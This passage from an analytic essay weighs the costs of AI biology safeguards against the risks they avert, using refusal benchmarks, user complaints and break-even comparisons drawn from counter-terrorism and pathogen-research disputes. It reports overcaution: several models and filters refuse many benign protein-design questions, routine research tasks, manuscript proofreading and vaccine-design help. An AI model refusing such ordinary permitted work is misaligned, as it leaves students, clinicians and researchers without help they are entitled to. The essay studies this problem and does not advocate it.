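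Developers of open-weight models would have to join too, and so far they have shown only modest restraint. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. CAISI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models covered only certain closed models, and only for cybersecurity risks. Even a much stronger agreement could not withdraw models people have already downloaded, so it would have to focus on help that no open-weight model can yet give.

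## Counting the cost to students, clinicians and researchers

The right side of the inequality, N × c, is the yearly loss to legitimate users. N is the number of their requests that a restriction blocks in a year, and c is the average loss from each. Developers could count the requests their classifiers flag, but none seems to publish the figure. Outside researchers have instead put sets of legitimate questions to the models and recorded how often they fail. They call a failure an over-refusal if the system refuses or downgrades a request it should have answered. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

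### Refusal rates and Youden's J

Weidener and colleagues put their 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models in May 2026, five times each. The models received a short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant, and a panel of other AI models classified the answers. All five researchers work for one company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and wrote for laboratories that want a language model to run their protein-design software. They therefore had an interest in showing that over-refusal is a problem.

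Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. On average, the models refused 20% of the benign prompts, which concern ordinary human proteins. Another 18% of the responses were incomplete or evasive. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | All refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
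| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 |

The last column measures how well a model tells risky requests from harmless ones. Youden's J comes from medical testing, where it compares how often a test is positive in sick people and in healthy ones. Here it is:

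J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

Suppose two models each receive 100 risky and 100 harmless requests. Model A refuses 95 of the risky requests and 90 of the harmless ones, while Model B refuses 80 of the risky requests and 5 of the harmless ones. Model A's higher overall refusal rate, 92.5% against 42.5%, makes it look safer, but it refuses harmless requests almost as often as risky ones. Its J, the share of risky requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, is therefore only 0.05, compared with 0.75 for Model B. A model that refused every request or none would have a J of zero.

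This is why Grok 4.20 ranks seventh of the 19 models by refusal rate and first by J, while Kimi K2.6 falls from first place to 13th. Opus 4.7 also did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It refused more than twice as many benign prompts, and it could not improve on the dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Weidener and colleagues call the change a regression. It clearly was one for legitimate users, but because the dual-use score could not rise, the test cannot show whether Opus 4.7 had become better at catching disguised requests.

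J also depends on which requests count as risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13 when the dual-use prompts count as risky, but 0.92 when the 15 overtly harmful prompts do, because it refused 96% of those. So Gemini is close to ideal for somebody who wants models to refuse only obvious weapons work, but nearly useless for somebody who also wants them to refuse design work on dangerous organisms. Much of that design work is legitimate, and refusing it hinders honest scientists even when the refusal raises J.

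J is also a poor guide to policy because it gives equal weight to both kinds of error and ignores how rare attackers are. Suppose a million biology requests include ten from attackers. Model B would block eight of those ten, along with about 50,000 harmless requests. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm the attackers could do and how much is lost when a harmless request is blocked, and J includes neither. Because nearly all requests are harmless, N depends almost entirely on the refusal rate for harmless requests.

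### Longer research tasks

When a chatbot declines a question, the user can ask another, but an AI agent may stop partway through a long task. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as agents, in 16 combinations of model and supporting software. Fourteen specialists adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 others that each concealed a hazard, for example in a genetic sequence that the agent had to inspect. Most of the tasks came with data files to analyse.

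The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more of the hazardous tasks also tended to refuse more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 16 combinations, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Wintermute and colleagues infer that the filters react to the wording of a request. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it would also be high if some companies were more cautious than others about everything. The higher refusal rate for routine tasks is better evidence, but the design of the test partly produced it. The routine tasks were generally full of words like "pathogen", whereas the specialists had avoided obvious warning words in the hazardous ones, so a filter that relies on wording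 was bound to do badly. The result shows that wording can easily make such filters refuse routine tasks and allow hazardous ones, but not how often they make these mistakes in ordinary use.

Most refusals came from filters that the companies run outside the model. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. The researchers hope that models which examine the biological data will eventually judge risk better than filters do. When they asked agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But in one such setup GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks on its own judgement, so asking a model to look for danger seems to make it reject more routine tasks as well as more hazardous ones.

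Some of these researchers have an interest in the result too. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* has 16 authors, eight of whom work for LatchBio or American Wetware, firms that use AI in biology. One of them, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, describes his daily experience with leading models in the paper as "one of frustration".

### Why over-refusal looks rare in one test and common in others

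Models rarely over-refuse on BioTIER's 144 harmless questions. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest, answering 76.3%, followed by Opus 4.7 at 78.7%. The other heavily safeguarded Claude models answered between 86% and 90%. SecureBio, which made the test, works to reduce biological risk, and its main funders for this work were Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving. Its interests therefore differ from those of the companies behind the other two tests.

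The tests differ mainly in what they count as legitimate.

| | BioTIER | RefusalBench | BioSecBench-Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | Questions about general biology, some on risky subjects | Design and analysis of human proteins | Tasks from published research, many involving pathogens or toxins |
| Form | One question, often conceptual | One request for a method or analysis | A long task, usually with data files |
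| Range of refusal rates | About 0% to 24% | 0% to 91.5% | 7% to 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 57.9% | About 44% |

GPT-5.5 would look harmless to legitimate users in the first column but severely restricted in the other two, probably because filters respond much more to practical work than to explanation. The four Claude models that Weidener and colleagues tested fit this pattern. On human proteins, they refused 10% of requests to predict a structure but 84% of requests to design an enzyme. Most models therefore refuse few requests from people trying to understand biology, but may refuse many from people doing practical work.

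The form of the request does not fully explain the differences in refusal rates. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all of the RefusalBench prompts but fewer than 30% of BioTIER's *risky* questions, and neither team explains why. The two teams used different services to access the models and gave them different instructions, which may have affected the results. A ranking of companies based on only one of these tests is unreliable.

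Even on BioTIER, the strictest models refused some harmless questions on subjects that do not border on risky ones. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 33 harmless questions. Of these, 23 were among the 60 questions on themes that SecureBio labels close to the boundary, a rate of 38%. The other ten were among the 84 questions on subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology, a rate of 12%. For Opus 4.7 the two rates were 35% and 8%. Marshall and colleagues reasonably emphasise the boundary in explaining these results, but a biologist refused one ordinary question in eight or twelve would find the tool unreliable.

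Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence that a developer can tighten its safeguards with little effect on harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate on BioTIER's risky questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate on the harmless ones changed by at most about two percentage points. Almost all of the July refusals came from a filter outside the model, compared with none in May, so Google had apparently added a filter that didn't block general biology.

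The evidence is weaker for working scientists. BioTIER's harmless questions are shorter and more conceptual than its risky ones, so a filter could block many questions about practical laboratory work and still score well. The risky questions also include the dual-use set that SecureBio would make available to verified scientists. When Gemini refuses one of those, the refusal counts as a success, even though it would also deny an answer to a virologist with a good reason for asking.

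None of the three tests included Claude Fable 5, whose June classifier blocked almost all biology. The tests also counted refusals without measuring their consequences, so a refusal that makes a student rephrase a question counts as one failure, the same as one that delays a laboratory by a week.

### Students

BioTIER gives some idea of which courses a strict filter would disrupt. Of its six harmless questions on each theme, neither Sonnet 4.6 nor Opus 4.7 consistently refused any on biochemistry, cell biology or genetics. Sonnet consistently refused five on the evolution of pathogens, three on the general biology of bacteria, fungi and prions, and one on virology. Opus consistently refused four, four and two. Six questions are too few for a precise rate, but a first-year biochemistry student would probably notice little, while a microbiology student would often be refused an answer.

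A student whose question is blocked usually loses little beyond the nuisance, because they can rephrase the question, open a textbook or try another chatbot.

Repeated blocks could do more harm than these nuisances combined. A student who learns that questions about viruses trigger warnings may stop asking them or come to think the subject is improper. SecureBio itself warns that refusing whenever in doubt could frustrate students and educators. Nobody seems to have measured whether blocks affect what students learn or which subjects they choose, so this harm remains a plausible guess.

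### Clinicians and patients

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 consistently refused comparatively few clinical questions. Of the six BioTIER questions about symptoms, vaccines and treatments, Sonnet consistently refused none and Opus refused one. Neither consistently refused any of the six questions about diagnosis and disease surveillance. Fable 5 would have served doctors and patients much worse in June, but Anthropic relaxed the model's filter in August, partly for their benefit.

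A refusal harms a clinician more than a student because the clinician's time is expensive and a patient may be waiting. In the worst case, the answer is only slightly poorer but concerns an unusual infection or a dangerous drug interaction. In the earlier formula, c = g × w + f, the gap between the models (g) would then be small, but the value of closing it (w) could be very large. Doctors can limit the harm by turning to reference books, colleagues and laboratory services. Some patients have none of these, and a chatbot may be their only quick source of advice.

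There is no good evidence on how often any of this happens. The three tests contain no real consultations, and no published study seems to have compared patients' outcomes with and without biology filters. Any claim about whether over-refusal has harmed patients is currently based on reasoning alone.

### Researchers in universities and companies

Researchers probably lose the most per request, because filters most often block the kind of work they do. The best descriptions of this harm come from unverified complaints. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, an academic describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline in August. Codex stopped with a notice about biological research. The same person had complained of a similar problem about a year earlier.

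An automated task is vulnerable in a way that a conversation is not, since a single refusal can end it while nobody is watching. Suppose that a task has 20 steps and a filter wrongly blocks 2% of steps at random. The chance of finishing is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

If a model refused 2% of steps at random, and any refusal ended the task, a third of 20-step tasks would fail, although a test of single questions would record only a 2% refusal rate. At 5% per step, nearly two thirds would fail. Real refusals are not random, because a filter triggered by a subject will probably block several steps of one task and none of another. Fewer tasks therefore fail than this calculation suggests, but the same people are affected every time. In an earlier protein-design exercise that Weidener and colleagues cite, three of six leading models refused every task.

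Others in the forum discussion describe smaller losses. A diabetes researcher complains that an extra safety check slows every reply and sometimes censors harmless requests. Another scientist could not get help proofreading a finished manuscript. A virologist in Taiwan asked whether the acidity inside infected cells changes during an infection, and got a warning instead of an answer. These accounts come from annoyed customers, and people whose requests went through had no reason to join in, so the accounts show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

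The discussion also shows that filters are hardest to get around for researchers without an institutional account. OpenAI offers looser limits through an access programme, but several users say they could not join as individuals. The virologist's university has no institutional account and no budget for one. A doctoral student in immunology in the United States, whose department pays for a personal account, reports being limited in half of their work. The academic with the stalled task argues that such rules widen the gaps for scientists in Brazil and other countries where equipment and software are already scarce.

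Such people cannot solve the problem by explaining who they are. Weidener and colleagues tested five models under four sets of instructions, one of which said the user was a credentialed researcher at a regulated institution. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points across the four sets. Ignoring claimed credentials is reasonable, because an attacker could claim them too, but it leaves an unaffiliated scientist with no way to be believed.

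Companies have more options. A biotechnology firm can usually prove its identity, negotiate access and send each part of a project to whichever model will do it. These arrangements take money and staff time, and a start-up may find them nearly as hard as a university laboratory does. For a firm designing enzymes or antibodies, the main risk is probably that a developer will change its filter without notice, so that a process that worked in May fails in July. Filters can also become less strict, as those of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 both did on BioTIER's risky questions over those weeks.

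### Moving to less guarded models

Blocked users often go elsewhere. The virologist in Taiwan writes of being forced to switch to other AI services. The diabetes researcher plans to return to Claude, which suggests that people do not always know which company's filters are stricter. A researcher in Nigeria has described asking ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help designing a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease endemic there. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their answers, but DeepSeek gave substantially more help, and the laboratory went on with its design.

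A researcher who switches to another model after a refusal loses about an hour if that model is as good, but may get a flawed design without noticing if it is worse. The researcher also leaves a service whose developer watches for misuse and may move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The lack of monitoring makes little difference when the user is honest, but the same refusals also send dishonest users to unmonitored models.

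A substitute that helps an attacker also helps a scientist, so the availability discount, a, has a counterpart on the cost side. But employers often decide which AI tools their staff may use, a limit that attackers don't face. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* reports that the US Department of Health and Human Services told its employees to stop using Claude because of a political dispute unrelated to biology filters. ChatGPT and Gemini remained available for authorised work. If the filters on those two services blocked an employee's question, the employee could not switch to Claude or, presumably, to a permissive model from abroad. For such employees, c can stay high even when the restriction barely slows an attacker.

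### When slower research costs lives

Research on infectious disease saves lives, so delaying it can cost lives. Suppose that a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a new vaccine would prevent half of those deaths. Each day of delay in introducing the vaccine then costs:

50,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 137 lives

Time matters even more during an outbreak. If cases double every week, they grow by about 10% a day. A team that takes effective action a day later therefore faces an epidemic about 10% larger, and if the final toll rises in proportion, about 10% more people die.

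Even a tiny effect of this kind could account for most of the average cost of a blocked request. Suppose filters block 10,000 requests from the vaccine's developers, and together these blocks delay the vaccine by a day. Each blocked request would then cause an average of 0.0137 deaths. At $3 million per life, the lower of the values mentioned earlier, the average cost would be about $41,000 a request, far more than the value of a student's lost minute.

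Blocking a vaccine researcher's questions may not delay the vaccine. Development involves animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval, so an afternoon lost in the second month may not change when the vaccine is ready. A block delays the result only if it holds up a step that everything else is waiting for. Such steps are more common in outbreak response, where a team may need to interpret a new genetic sequence or design a diagnostic test within days. Outbreak teams are also more likely to ask practical questions about dangerous pathogens, which filters block most readily.

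There seems to be no documented case of a biology filter delaying a vaccine or worsening an outbreak. The Nigerian laboratory got its help from another model. Critics who argue that filters could cause deaths are relying on a harm that is plausible, possibly large and so far unobserved. Supporters of restriction describe an AI-assisted pandemic in the same way, so a consistent assessment would estimate a probability for each.

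### Rough values for N and c

Estimating N requires knowing how many people ask AI models about biology. The best public data concern health and teaching. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reported about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. Roughly 6% concerned health, fitness and personal care, and about 10% were requests for teaching. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. Nobody has published a comparable figure for biology, so its share has to be assumed.

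A service of that size would get about 94 billion requests for teaching a year. If one in 20 concerns biology, students send 4.7 billion biology questions. A filter that wrongly stopped 2% of them, a rate that most models stayed below on BioTIER, would block 94 million. One as strict as Sonnet 4.6 would block about 1.1 billion, and one like Fable's June classifier would block nearly all of them. These estimates are for a very popular service adopting each filter, and Fable's own user base is presumably smaller.

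Users send about 56 billion health messages a year. Most are about exercise, diet or minor complaints and would not trigger a biology filter. If the filter blocked one in a thousand of all health messages, it would block 56 million a year.

Suppose a million life scientists each send 1,000 biology requests a year. A filter that refused 2% of them would block 20 million requests. GPT-5.5's filter reached a 40% refusal rate on routine research tasks, and at that rate 400 million requests would be blocked. That figure is probably too high, since those tasks contained far more alarming words than most biologists use in a normal week.

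We can approximate the cost of each block by valuing the time it wastes. For the table, we assume that a student loses one minute valued at $15 an hour, a patient two minutes at $20 an hour and a clinician five minutes at $100 an hour. A researcher usually loses five minutes at $50 an hour, but one block in a hundred stops an automated task and wastes a full working day, worth $400. Those rare stoppages add $4 to the average cost of blocking a researcher, roughly doubling it.

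| Group | N, blocked requests a year | c, average cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 94 million to 1.1 billion | $0.25 |
| Patients | Most of 56 million | $0.70 |
| Clinicians | A small part of the same 56 million | $8 |
| Researchers | 20 million to 400 million | $8 |

The message counts, the shares for health and teaching, and the refusal rates come from data. The other figures are assumptions that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The values of c also assume that the user gets no answer at first but soon finds one elsewhere. They leave out the questions people stop asking once they expect a refusal, and deaths from delayed research, for which there is no evidence to base an average on.

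Valuing time by wages also hides part of the loss. A day lost by a scientist who earns $5 an hour counts for a tenth as much as a day lost by one who earns $50, even if the first was working on Lassa fever and had no other expert to ask. This table would therefore show a low cost for a filter that mostly blocked researchers in poor countries.

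## Calculating the break-even and finding what moves it

Every term in the inequality now has at least a rough value. The two example calculations below use illustrative round numbers. Both start from Righetti's central estimate that AI help adds 12,000 deaths a year. He values that damage at roughly $100 billion, which implies that preventing one death is worth about $8.3 million.

| Input | General knowledge | High-risk detail |
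|---|---|---|
| H, deaths a year that AI help adds | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| s, share resting on the withheld knowledge | 1% | 60% |
| a, share available elsewhere | 95% | 50% |
| e, share of the rest that the restriction stops | 50% | 70% |
| v, value of preventing one death | $8.3 million | $8.3 million |
| N, legitimate requests blocked a year | 1 billion | 20 million |
| c, average cost of each | $0.50 | $20 |

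Withholding general knowledge prevents:

12,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.95) × 0.5 = 3 deaths a year

Preventing them is worth about $25 million. Blocking a billion requests costs $500 million, so the restriction costs 20 times what it is worth.

Withholding high-risk detail prevents:

12,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.7 = 2,520 deaths a year

That is worth about $21 billion and costs $400 million, so the benefit is about 52 times the cost.

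The two restrictions cost nearly the same, but the second prevents 840 times as many deaths. Most of that difference comes from s, which is 60 times as high for high-risk detail. Most of the rest comes from a, because the share that attackers could not get elsewhere is ten times as large for high-risk detail (50% compared with 5%).

If H is 300,000, near the top of Righetti's 90% range, withholding general knowledge prevents 75 deaths a year, worth about $625 million, and the restriction passes. His upper limit of 305,000 slightly overstates H because it includes deaths that would happen without AI, but an H of 241,000 would be enough for the restriction to pass.

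### Break-even analysis in counter-terrorism

That figure of 241,000 is a break-even value. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends that regulators who lack important knowledge work out how large a rule's benefits must be to justify it. They can then ask whether benefits of that size are believable, which may be easier than estimating the benefits directly.

The political scientist John Mueller and the risk specialist Mark Stewart have used this method to assess spending on counter-terrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, calculated that the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They assumed, generously in their view, that the extra money removed 45% of the risk. For attacks that each cause $100 million in damage, the break-even number is:

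$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 attacks a year

The spending would therefore have been worthwhile only if, without it, terrorists would have carried out more than four such attacks a day. For attacks like the London bombings of 2005, with an estimated loss of $5 billion, the break-even rate was 33 a year. For a nuclear explosion in central New York, with an estimated loss of $5 trillion, it was one every 30 years.

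The method does not always count against security spending. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) found that the FBI's $3 billion counter-terrorism budget would pay for itself if it removed 90% of the risk and an attack as costly as the September 11 attacks would otherwise happen once every 60 years. They accepted that some people might find this plausible.

One objection is that a death from terrorism matters more than a death from an accident. Radicalisation Research's *corrective that goes too far* summarises Byman's reply to an earlier article by Mueller. Byman argued that intent should affect the size of the response, since people grieve more for a murdered relative than for one hit by a car. A study for the US Department of Homeland Security similarly suggested doubling the usual value of a life, then $6 million to $7 million, for victims of terrorism.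 Mueller and Stewart preferred to keep the usual value and add the wider economic and psychological harm separately. The choice makes no difference for general biology, because doubling v raises the benefit only to $50 million.

The wider harm from an epidemic could matter more, since the inequality includes only deaths and not illness, school closures or economic damage. But these other losses would have to be worth 19 times as much as the deaths for the restriction on general knowledge to break even.

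Break-even analysis also has a weakness that its supporters acknowledge. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* says it falls short of a full cost-benefit analysis, because regulators use it when important variables are missing. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, notes that the probability of the harm may be one of them. Regulators can use the method to calculate how large that probability must be, but somebody still has to judge whether it is that large.

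Mueller and Stewart could base this judgement on experience. They counted 19 people killed in the United States by Islamist terrorists in the twelve years after 2001, so hundreds of large attacks a year seemed implausible. They also argued that anyone expecting a sharp increase in destruction should explain why terrorists would suddenly become more capable. People worried about AI and biology can answer that the models are new and may teach skills that few attackers had. The historical record is therefore a weaker guide here, and it was already limited because deliberate epidemics are rare.

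The break-even values are easier to judge as epidemics than as deaths per year. If each epidemic kills an average of 2.5 million people, withholding general knowledge breaks even if unrestricted AI help would cause one extra epidemic about every ten years. Withholding high-risk detail breaks even at one extra epidemic about every 11,000 years.

Most forecasts fall between these two values, but not all. In the later panel of forecasters, a quarter put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.005% (one in 20,000 years) or less. If they are right and AI adds no more than that to the yearly chance, even the restriction on high-risk detail fails to break even with the other inputs unchanged. But their forecasts may have assumed that companies would keep their safeguards, in which case the risk without safeguards would be higher.

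### Which inputs can reverse each verdict

The next table gives the break-even value of each input when the others stay at their illustrative values.

| Input | General knowledge fails unless | High-risk detail passes unless |
|---|---|---|
| H | It exceeds 241,000 | It is below 230 |
| s | It exceeds 20% | It is below 1.1% |
| a | No value is low enough | It exceeds 99% |
| e | No value is high enough | It is below 1.3% |
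| v | It exceeds $167 million | It is below $160,000 |
| N | It is below 50 million | It exceeds 1.05 billion |
| c | It is below 2.5 cents | It exceeds $1,050 |

Changing either a or e alone would not make the benefit of restricting general knowledge exceed the cost. If attackers could get none of the knowledge elsewhere, the benefit would be $498 million, just short of the cost. If the restriction stopped every attacker who depended on that knowledge, the benefit would be $50 million.

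Changing the assumed value of a life cannot reverse either conclusion within any range that governments use. At $3 million, the low value that Righetti considers defensible worldwide, withholding high-risk detail is still worth about $7.6 billion. At $14 million, twice the top of the range that Mueller and Stewart cite, withholding general knowledge is worth only $42 million.

A block on general knowledge might affect fewer than 50 million requests or cost a student less than 2.5 cents, but the break-even values for N and c are harder to reach than this suggests, because both inputs depend on e. For example, a filter that wrongly stops 2% of students' questions affects about 94 million requests but leaves the other 98% of the material available, so e must be far below 50%. Stopping half of the 4.7 billion biology questions students might ask, at 25 cents each, would cost about $590 million.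 The illustrative $500 million is therefore reasonable for a service as popular as ChatGPT.

A fallback to a good model could bring c down to a few cents, but it would lower e as well.

The value of s deserves more attention, because "general knowledge" includes routine laboratory technique as well as textbook facts. The laboratory trial of 2025 suggested that help with cell culture might account for about a fifth of AI's contribution in a scenario like Righetti's. Using 20% for s gives:

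12,000 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 60 deaths a year

This is worth $498 million. Fewer people ask about technique than about biology in general, and the earlier estimates for blocked researchers ranged from $160 million to $3.2 billion a year. On these numbers, a company could make a case for withholding routine technique.

That case probably fails because of a. The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months, so attackers can now download help of about that quality. If they can get 99% of that help elsewhere, the benefit falls to $100 million, less than the lowest estimate of the cost. For textbook facts, s is closer to zero than to 20%, and even the illustrative 1% may be too high.

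For high-risk detail, *a* ranges from 0.08 to 0.83 in the earlier examples. The benefit is then between $7 billion and $38 billion, and the restriction passes across that whole range. It would still pass if filters blocked 400 million requests from researchers at a cost of $8 each, or $3.2 billion in total. However, *a* could exceed 0.99 if a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards.

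We have little direct evidence for e, because refusal tests measure how often a model declines a dangerous question, not how often a determined attacker ultimately fails. But e would have to be below 1.3% to reverse the conclusion, so restricting high-risk detail can be worthwhile even if most attackers eventually get past the restriction.

Harm from slower research is the most serious threat to this verdict. The restriction prevents 2,520 deaths and blocks 20 million legitimate requests, or about one death prevented for every 8,000 requests blocked. If blocked requests caused deaths at the same rate, through delayed vaccines or poorer outbreak response, they would cancel the benefit. In the earlier vaccine example, blocking 10,000 requests delayed a vaccine by a day and led to 137 deaths. The verdict would reverse if only about 1% of all blocked requests did as much harm as those. Nobody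 has documented such a case, but a company could reduce this risk cheaply by making sure its filters rarely block people who work on vaccines and outbreaks.

### Changing H and a together

H and a are both uncertain, so the next table varies both. It gives the yearly benefit of each restriction for several combinations, with the other inputs as before. Bold figures exceed the restriction's cost, which is $500 million for general knowledge and $400 million for high-risk detail.

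| Withheld | a | H = 1,000 | H = 12,000 | H = 50,000 | H = 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | $8 million | $100 million | $415 million | **$2.5 billion** |
| General knowledge | 95% | $2 million | $25 million | $104 million | **$623 million** |
| General knowledge | 99% | $0.4 million | $5 million | $21 million | $125 million |
| High-risk detail | 50% | **$1.7 billion** | **$21 billion** | **$87 billion** | **$523 billion** |
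| High-risk detail | 90% | $349 million | **$4.2 billion** | **$17 billion** | **$105 billion** |
| High-risk detail | 99% | $35 million | **$418 million** | **$1.7 billion** | **$10 billion** |

The 50,000 column uses the approximate mean of Righetti's results, which is a better value for H than the median of 12,000. Using the mean makes the case for withholding high-risk detail much stronger, but it still does not justify restricting general knowledge, even if a is only 80%.

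With H at 300,000, withholding general knowledge passes if a is 95% and fails if a is 99%. I think 99% is closer to the truth, because a student or an attacker can get a correct explanation of the immune system from many sources.

The table also assumes that s stays at 1% as H rises. Whether it does depends on why H rises. If more people want to start an epidemic, or if epidemics kill more people than expected, every kind of help becomes more dangerous and s need not change. But if H rises because AI has become very good at guiding people through laboratory work, textbook facts make up a smaller share of its help. If H rose 25-fold for this reason alone, s would fall from 1% to 0.04%, and withholding general knowledge would still prevent only three deaths a year.

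### How informed people came to disagree by a factor of millions

Virologists and epidemiologists made a similar calculation in a dispute over laboratory-made pandemic pathogens. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had altered an avian influenza virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for people. In 2014 the US government paused funding for such research while it considered the risk of an accident.

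Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause. They started from four infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of US work with dangerous agents, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this rate by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, and then by the number of people a pandemic might kill. The result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year of this work.

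Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), began with the same accident reports. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate below one in 70,000 for each person working for a year. He then reduced it further:

- by a factor of ten for his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and other precautions
- by 65% for vaccination and by 80% for antiviral drugs

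This left one infection in a million years for a laboratory with ten workers. He also divided the chance of further spread by 100 because treated workers would release less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus had adapted to ferrets. He concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

In *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Klotz (2015) accepted Fouchier's rate of infection for the sake of argument, but not his estimate of spread. Assuming a 10% chance that an infection would start a pandemic that killed 140 million people, Klotz still calculated 14 expected deaths a year for each laboratory.

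| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Klotz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory per year | 0.2% | Below 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 10% |
| Deaths in a pandemic | 2 million to 1.4 billion | No figure | 140 million |
| Expected deaths per laboratory per year | 2,000 to 1.4 million | No figure | 14 |

At the upper ends of their ranges, Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate of the yearly chance of spread is about 40 million times Fouchier's. Some of the gap is legitimate, because they estimated the risk at an ordinary high-containment laboratory and he described an unusually careful one. But three of Fouchier's round numbers, the factor of 10 for precautions and the two reductions of 100, account for a factor of 100,000.

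Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the factor of ten and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. They thought vaccines and drugs would reduce a worker's infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, not 100, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protection twice, since many workers in the accident data had already received vaccines or prompt treatment.

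Their reply also explained why a record of no infections does not prove that the rate is tiny. A standard rule puts the upper limit on the rate at three divided by the number of observations. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is about 0.15% a year, only slightly below the 0.2% they had started with.

Their most important objection was that safeguards can fail together. Fouchier multiplied his reductions as though the safeguards were independent. But in three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment because they mistakenly believed it was safe. One such mistake can bypass the cabinets, the vaccinations and the quarantine at once. An AI company would make the same error if it multiplied the success rates of several classifiers, since an attacker who switches to an open-weight model avoids all of them.

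In his *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"* (2015), Fouchier agreed that his factor of ten needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the viruses and that safety measures could not stop a deliberate theft. But he objected that Klotz had not justified the 10% chance of spread and that 140 million deaths exceeded anything in the history of influenza. He was right that the 10% figure mattered, because replacing it with his own estimate of about one in 100,000 would reduce Klotz's 14 deaths a year to about one death in 700 years.

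The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) used figures from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to estimate the chance of a pandemic at 1.8 in 100,000 for ten laboratories over ten years. Per laboratory per year, that is at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and about 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's figure for any spread at all.

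Rozell, in *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (2015), reviewed the earlier exchange and doubted that another calculation would produce agreement. The two sides disagreed about both the numbers and what counted as evidence. Fouchier, for example, dismissed the recent US incidents because they had caused no infections, while his critics saw them as proof that safety procedures fail. Rozell recommended redesigning experiments to remove the hazard where possible, which can be done without settling the exact risk.

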